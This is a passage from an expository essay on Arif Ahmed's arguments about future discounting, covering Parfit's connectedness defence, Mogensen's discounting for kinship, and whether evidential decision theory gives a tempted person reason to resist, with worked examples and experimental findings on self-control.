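His second reply is that Alice only needs to know that character traits tend to outlast everyday memories. She can then work out that the longer-lasting connections will make up a growing share of those that remain, so her connectedness will decline at a slowing proportional rate. This is the stronger reply, because almost everyone knows this much about traits and memories. Someone who knows it and still estimates an exponential decline is mistaken about her own mind.

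Uncertainty does not lead to exponential discounting by itself, either. If Alice thinks that all her connections decay at one rate but is unsure which, the share she expects to keep is an average of several exponential curves, and such an average falls more and more slowly. (Whether she is then exploitable depends on what she learns as the days pass, as it did for Sozou's discounter, who did not know her risk of death.)

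Another worry is that connections may not decay steadily. Alice might expect a severe psychological disruption at a particular time, and the model would fail for any period that included it. Ahmed answers that Parfit's defence should also work for periods when a person expects nothing unusual, and that the model fits those periods.

### Two systems and lines of descent

The mathematics applies to any mixture of things that fade at different rates, so Ahmed extends it beyond Parfit. Some psychologists think two systems in the mind, one impatient and one patient, jointly produce a person's decisions. Suppose each system discounts exponentially, and for each day of delay the impatient one keeps half of a reward's value and the patient one keeps four fifths. If the person's valuation is the average of the two, her discount values are the ones in the table above. She is delay-inconsistent and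 exploitable, although neither system would be on its own. Ahmed does not count this against the theory, because its proponents are not trying to show that such discounting is rational. The theory may still explain why people discount as they do.

His other extension concerns how a society should value the welfare of future generations. Someone might measure the present value of that welfare by the proportion of people now alive who will enjoy it themselves or have descendants who do. If some family lines are more likely to die out than others, the more durable lines will make up a growing share of those that remain, as the uranium does. The discount rate will then fall over time, so a society that used it would be delay-inconsistent. Ahmed mentions this only in passing and is not sure anyone holds this view.

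Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*, defends a related form of discounting, which he calls discounting for kinship. Most people think we may be partial to our children, who will make up the next generation. We may also favour our grandchildren, but less strongly, and later descendants less still. In Ahmed's imagined society, discounting depends on how many family lines survive, while in Mogensen's view it depends on how close the relationship is.

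Parfit objected that kinship could not justify a constant discount rate. Partiality adds to the concern we owe to everyone, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen agrees. He points out that a rate of 1.5% a year would be acceptable over 500 years only if we valued a benefit to one of ourselves above the same benefit to each of 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would be excessive clan loyalty. Like continuity in Ahmed's weighted average, the concern we owe to everyone is a fixed amount added to a fading one, so the discount rate falls over time even if partiality fades exponentially.

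Mogensen accepts that a falling discount rate leads to dynamic inconsistency but denies that this is a fault in a society. Neither person is inconsistent when one believes what the other denies. Likewise, later generations are different people with different loyalties, so they may reasonably overturn their ancestors' plans. This answers the charge of irrationality but does not prevent waste. One generation could move well-being from an earlier date to a later one, and the next could move it back on terms that left people at both dates worse off.

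Parfit's defenders could borrow this reply, since Parfit compares a person's identity over time to a nation's. It may have some force for forty-year plans. But Alice makes her two trades only a day apart, and over a day she is about as closely connected to herself as anyone ever is.

Discounting for kinship also gives people no reason to prefer present strangers to future ones, so it seems not to help a rich country choose between aid to poor countries now and cuts in emissions that will benefit those countries' future inhabitants. Mogensen suggests that such decisions belong to the world community as a whole. He imagines two parents who can save two people from drowning, but only by acting together. One child of each parent is in the water, along with a stranger. Each parent wants to save their own child and has no reason to care whether the other person saved is the stranger or the other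 parent's child, but together they have most reason to save both children. Everyone now alive might likewise share a reason to favour the next generation, their children, over later generations.

### What the argument leaves standing

Ahmed argues that an exponential discounter lacks Parfit's justification for discounting, but his argument gives no reason to call her irrational. Under simple discounting, the justification would apply to her only if all her connections decayed at the same rate. Ahmed thinks it would be a serious qualification of Parfit's view if it worked only for such beings.

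Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, lists Ahmed among philosophers who hold that future discounting is irrational, which is a broader claim than the one he defends. A footnote in *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* counts a 2019 work of his among direct challenges to exponential discounting as a standard of rationality. That description does not fit *Rationality and Future Discounting*, in which exponential discounting is the only stationary kind that escapes exploitation.

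Mogensen cites Ahmed for the claim that, on Parfit's view of persons, prudentially rational preferences may be dynamically inconsistent. Ahmed does argue for that connection, but he takes the inconsistency as a reason to doubt that Parfit has shown such preferences to be rational.

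## How resisting one temptation can be evidence of resisting the next

Alice could have protected herself by paying for a commitment, but people often face temptation without one. In *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Ahmed asks whether they can have a reason to resist at a moment when they would rather give in.

### One episode or two

Pettigrew explains Ahmed's answer with Thoma's coffee break example. You have watched one episode and now want a second. You will face the same choice in every coffee break for the rest of your working life. You want to give in today but stop after one episode on every later day, because a second episode tempts you only when you are about to choose.

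You would prefer to stop today if doing so made you likely enough to stop on the later days. Ahmed doubts that it has this effect, but he thinks stopping today is probably evidence that you will stop next time. On causal decision theory, this evidence is irrelevant and you should watch the second episode. On evidential decision theory, it is relevant and may be strong enough to make stopping the better choice.

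Such choices are examples of self-signalling, in which an act gives the agent evidence about herself. Ahmed gives the subject a chapter in his 2021 book, where he sums up evidential decision theory as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." In the coffee break, you would most like to learn that you will watch the second episode today and stop after one on every later day. But watching it today is evidence that you won't stop later, so you can't expect both. Ahmed also holds that decision-making is as subject to outside influence as digestion. If so, whatever leads you to give in today may also lead you to give in tomorrow.

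### How strong the evidence must be

The figures in this illustration are not Ahmed's. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, who can again have 6 units of well-being now or 10 a day later, faces this choice every week. She gains 1 unit by giving in today. Judged today, resisting next week is worth 0.36 (1.11 less 0.75), resisting the week after is worth 0.23, and resisting in ten weeks is worth 0.05. Resisting on all ten later occasions is worth about 1.32.

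The table shows her four possible outcomes, valued today and measured from the worst of them.

| | She resists on all ten later occasions | She gives in on all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She resists now | 1.32 | 0 |
| She gives in now | 2.32 | 1 |

She is 1 unit better off if she gives in now, whatever she does later. A causal decision theorist will therefore advise her to give in, for the same reason he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

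An evidential decision theorist will ask how likely she is to resist later, given each choice today. Let p be the probability that she resists on any later occasion if she resists today, and q the probability if she gives in today. Resisting is worth 1.32p and giving in is worth 1 + 1.32q, so she should resist if p − q is more than about 0.76. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, resisting is worth slightly more (1.19, compared with 1.13 for giving in). If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, she should give in.

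This is a demanding standard, but it becomes easier to meet when the temptation is more frequent or lasts longer.

| Number of later occasions | Rise in probability needed, if weekly | Rise in probability needed, if daily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | More than 1, so impossible | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 52 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Coffee breaks suit Ahmed's argument well because they come almost every day. The argument gives no reason to resist to an exponential discounter who values the two rewards at 6 and 5 when she chooses. She prefers the 6 units on every later occasion too, so evidence that she will resist later is bad news for her.

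### Two directions of argument

Pettigrew points out that someone who already accepts evidential decision theory can conclude that rationality may require her to resist temptation, and that someone who is already sure that rationality requires this can conclude that evidential decision theory is right, since causal decision theory implies that she should give in.

The second argument is more ambitious but less secure, because it requires us to be sure that resisting is rational even when it has no good effects on later conduct. Most people probably formed their opinion of self-control from cases in which resisting once makes it easier to resist again, and causal decision theory accounts for that effect. Many people also admire someone who resists a temptation she will never meet again. Evidential decision theory doesn't give her the kind of reason to resist that Ahmed describes, so if this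 admiration tracks what is rational, neither theory explains it.

### Bargaining between successive selves

Ainslie, whose work Ahmed cites, reached a similar idea from psychology. He describes a person's successive selves as in limited warfare. They share some goals, such as staying sober in the long run, but disagree about others, such as getting drunk tonight. He compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in each round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

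Players in the ordinary game may cooperate because they fear retaliation. A person's later selves can't retaliate against an earlier one, but they can lose confidence. If an alcoholic takes one drink, she will have less reason to expect to stay sober, and so less reason to refuse the next drink. Ainslie thinks she treats each choice as a test case for all the later ones.

He also argues that hyperbolic discounting makes this work, because distant rewards keep enough of their value to add up. Suppose four rewards of 10 units arrive at intervals of ten days, starting in ten days, and an exponential and a hyperbolic discounter both value the first at 1 unit. The exponential discounter values all four together at 1.11 units, and the hyperbolic discounter values them at 2.15. With ten rewards, the exponential total is still 1.11, but the hyperbolic total rises to 3.08.

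Much depends on which choices a person regards as similar. Someone who drinks on New Year's Eve can tell herself that the occasion is special and says nothing about the rest of the year, but she could then make the same excuse for her birthday, or for Saturdays. Ainslie thinks it helps to have a clear line between some and none. He cites findings that about half of alcoholics eventually stop drinking but only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off, and dieters have no such line because they must eat something. (There may of course be other reasons why it is hard to keep weight off.)

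Ainslie's account differs from Ahmed's because it includes a causal link between choices. If a lapse damages a person's confidence, and lower confidence leads to more lapses, then the first lapse helps to cause the others. *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) describes a jogger who gets out of bed on a wet morning because she believes that today's decision will causally influence later ones. A causal decision theorist could also advise her to get up. To separate evidential from causal decision theory, Ahmed needs cases in which resisting now remains good evidence of resisting later even after allowing for all such effects.

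In Ainslie's best-known thought experiment, an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. In another version, the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. She seems to have no reason in either version to refuse the cigarette she wants, and Ainslie infers that refusing it matters only as a precedent. But given the angel's news, the cigarette can neither affect her later smoking nor be evidence about it, so the thought experiment does not show which of these matters in ordinary cases.

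### Experiments on linked choices

Ahmed also cites an experiment that Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello published in 2001. They used an auction to find the smallest early payment that each student would prefer to a larger, later one. They then offered five such choices, several days apart, under three conditions. One group expected to choose separately each time. Another made a single choice that settled all five. A third also expected to choose separately, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best guide to how they would choose every time.

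Ainslie reports that far more students took the larger rewards when one choice settled all five than when they expected to make each choice separately. The students who had heard the suggestion fell in between. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern when they offered slices of pizza instead of money.

The suggestion produced the situation closest to Ahmed's, because those students remained free to choose differently later but had a reason to treat the first choice as evidence. But Ainslie and colleagues object that the instructions stated as fact the idea the experiment was meant to test. The students may just have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. The experimenters also deceived them, since the later choices never took place, and did not account for people being more patient when more money is at stake.

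Ainslie and colleagues ran their own experiment with 230 people, who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one in 28 days. Some made only this choice, while others made it as part of a series, with one or two similar choices about later dates. In the researchers' statistical model, exponential discounting accounted for about 30% of single choices, and this share was 44 percentage points higher when people faced a series. The estimate of that difference is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 82 points. People made all the choices in a series side by side, even when they were free to choose differently in each, so nobody had to predict their own later choices.

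Another experiment addresses the worry about larger sums. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) asked 252 people to choose between a hypothetical $500 now and $1,000 later, and then between the same totals split into three or nine instalments. People were willing to wait longer when the payments came in instalments, and longest when there were nine. The results were close to those predicted by adding up the hyperbolically discounted value of each payment. This supports adding the values as in the illustration above, but because one choice settled every instalment, it doesn't show that people treat a free choice today as evidence about their later ones.

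People may be less strict with themselves when they expect to choose freely again. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 80 students a free rental of either a serious film that they would feel good about later or an undemanding one that was more fun. Of the students who expected to choose only once, 57.5% took the undemanding film, compared with 80% of those who knew they would choose again the following week. Khan and Dhar think the second group felt less guilty because they expected to choose a serious film next time. In a separate experiment, such predictions proved too optimistic.

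This finding is awkward for Ahmed if he wants to explain how people actually resist temptation. Someone who is confident that she will behave well next week, whatever she does today, learns little from resisting about how she will behave later. In the weekly example with ten later occasions, she has no evidential reason to resist if she thinks that even after giving in today she would have more than about a 24% chance of resisting each time. But if her optimism is unfounded, the argument may still show what she would have reason to do if she judged the evidence correctly.

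### What the tempted person already knows

A similar difficulty arises for people who know themselves well. If you already know that you nearly always stop after one episode, stopping today gives you almost no new evidence about whether you will stop next time. Ahmed himself uses this kind of reasoning elsewhere to answer a standard objection to evidential decision theory.

In the objection's example, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. You would enjoy smoking a little, but you care much more about avoiding cancer. Smoking is evidence that you have the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to imply that you should not smoke, even though abstaining would not protect you. Ahmed's reply is known as the tickle defence. The gene presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and you can tell whether you have that desire. Once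 you know, smoking is no further evidence of the gene, so you may as well smoke.

The same defence need not undermine Ahmed's account of temptation, because today's choice can reveal more than the strength of your desire. You can already feel in the coffee break how much you want the second episode, so a choice that revealed only that would tell you nothing new. But you may not know whether you will act on the desire. People with equally strong cravings do not all give in, and a person can be unsure whether she is the kind who does until she chooses.

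Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, doubts that rational people must know their own desires. Decision theory requires them to choose what is best given their beliefs and desires, and they can do this without being able to report either. If Schwarz is right, the tickle defence is weaker and Ahmed has more trouble with the smoking case, but temptation is less of a problem for him because people can learn more from their choices.

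Schwarz also describes a second argument of Ahmed's about smoking, which doesn't assume that people know their desires. Suppose you know that if you refrain, it will be because smoking would be bad news. Refraining then shows only that you tend to follow evidential decision theory, and that tendency has nothing to do with your genes. If you stop in the coffee-break case because stopping is good news about later days, you also learn that you act on such reasons, but here the discovery is useful because you will have the same reasons tomorrow. So Ahmed can consistently treat the two cases differently.

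A long record of past choices causes more trouble, because even a record of resisting weakens a person's evidential reason to resist again. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often she resists, and thinks every frequency equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after resisting s times on n occasions she should put her chance of resisting on any later occasion at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The first time she is tempted, resisting would put this chance at 2/3 and giving in would put it at 1/3. That difference of 0.33 is enough to favor resisting if she faces the temptation on each of the next ten days. After one earlier choice the difference is only 0.25, which is slightly too little, and after ten it is 0.08.

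Ainslie would expect the opposite, because he thinks people with a long record of resisting have more to lose from a lapse. Both views can be right about different people. Laplace's rule treats a lapse as one more observation among many. But an ex-smoker may reasonably think that one cigarette after ten years would mark the start of a new pattern, in which case smoking it would be very bad news.

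It also matters whether the person knows when the temptations will end. Resisting the last temptation can't be evidence about any later choice, so evidential decision theory favours giving in to it. If she is sure she will follow the theory then, she already knows she will give in, so resisting the temptation before it gives her no evidence about the last one. She can repeat this reasoning for each earlier temptation, back to today's. The same reasoning leads rational players to defect throughout a prisoner's dilemma that they will repeat a known number of times. She can avoid this conclusion if the series has no known end, or if she is unsure what she will do. Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne, two other contributors to Bermúdez's volume, think people should be unsure, because everyone sometimes resists.

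### Resolutions and teams

Ahmed's account has an advantage over McClennen's policy of resolute choice. The philosopher Richard Holton suggests that resolutions make resolute choice possible. Bermúdez objects that Holton does not explain how someone could reconsider her resolution when tempted and rationally decide to keep it. On Ahmed's account, she can reconsider as much as she likes, because what she now wants for later days gives her a reason to resist.

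Natalie Gold suggests instead that a person's successive selves can think as a team, an idea she had already applied to weakness of will in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* (2013). People sometimes ask "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?", and then play their part in whatever is best for the group. If the self in the coffee break asks "What should we do?" on behalf of her earlier and later selves, she will stop after one episode.

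Thoma's objection to McClennen also applies to teams. If the selves are really separate, rationality can't require them to form a team, just as it can't require colleagues to form one. Pettigrew suggests a compromise in which each self is like the temporary leader of an activist group, who may give extra weight to her own preferences while she is in charge but must also give some weight to everyone else's.

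Ahmed appeals only to what the tempted person wants now, so he does not need to settle how the selves are related. This also limits his reason for resisting to temptations that will come again, while a team of selves could also resist one that comes only once.

### Other models of temptation

Preference reversals alone are not enough to support Ahmed's argument, which also depends on how people discount. Someone who discounts exponentially, with a daily factor of 0.5 for the 6 units and 0.55 for the 10 units, also reverses her preference. She gains 0.5 units by giving in now, while resisting on ten later weekly occasions is worth only about 0.04 units to her today, so she should give in even if resisting now guaranteed that she would resist every time. If the temptation came daily, the later occasions would be worth about 0.7 units, and she should resist now only if doing so were strong evidence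 that she would resist later.

Laibson's formula has the opposite effect. Suppose someone halves the value of everything that isn't immediate but doesn't otherwise discount. She gains 1 unit by giving in now, and resisting is worth 2 units on each later occasion, however distant. With ten later occasions, she should resist if doing so raises the probability of resisting each time by more than 0.05. So Ahmed's argument doesn't require exactly hyperbolic discounting, but it does require distant rewards to keep much of their value. Green and Myerson find that a modified curve, which they call hyperboloid, fits people's choices better than the standard hyperbola.

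Thoma and the philosopher Alfred Mele think a person can be tempted without changing her mind about what is best. They distinguish between her considered judgement about her options and the preferences that move her to act. In the coffee break, you might feel driven to watch the second episode while still judging it better to stop. If so, you already have a sufficient reason to stop, and evidence about later days can at most help you act on it.

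Many psychologists have explained self-control as a strength that people can use up. In the experiment that made this idea famous, students who had eaten radishes while resisting freshly baked cookies gave up sooner on a difficult puzzle. But Bermúdez notes that when many laboratories later tried to reproduce the effect, they found little evidence for it. Ainslie adds that people who expect a demanding task show the same loss of self-control as people who have just completed one, so exhaustion can't be the explanation.

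Ahmed thinks people's confidence that they will resist temptation matters more than their strength of will. Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath report that abstaining for the day takes little effort. They would learn very little about themselves from abstaining once more, so if Ahmed's argument gives them a reason to abstain, the reason must be that smoking on the Sabbath would be evidence that they had changed.
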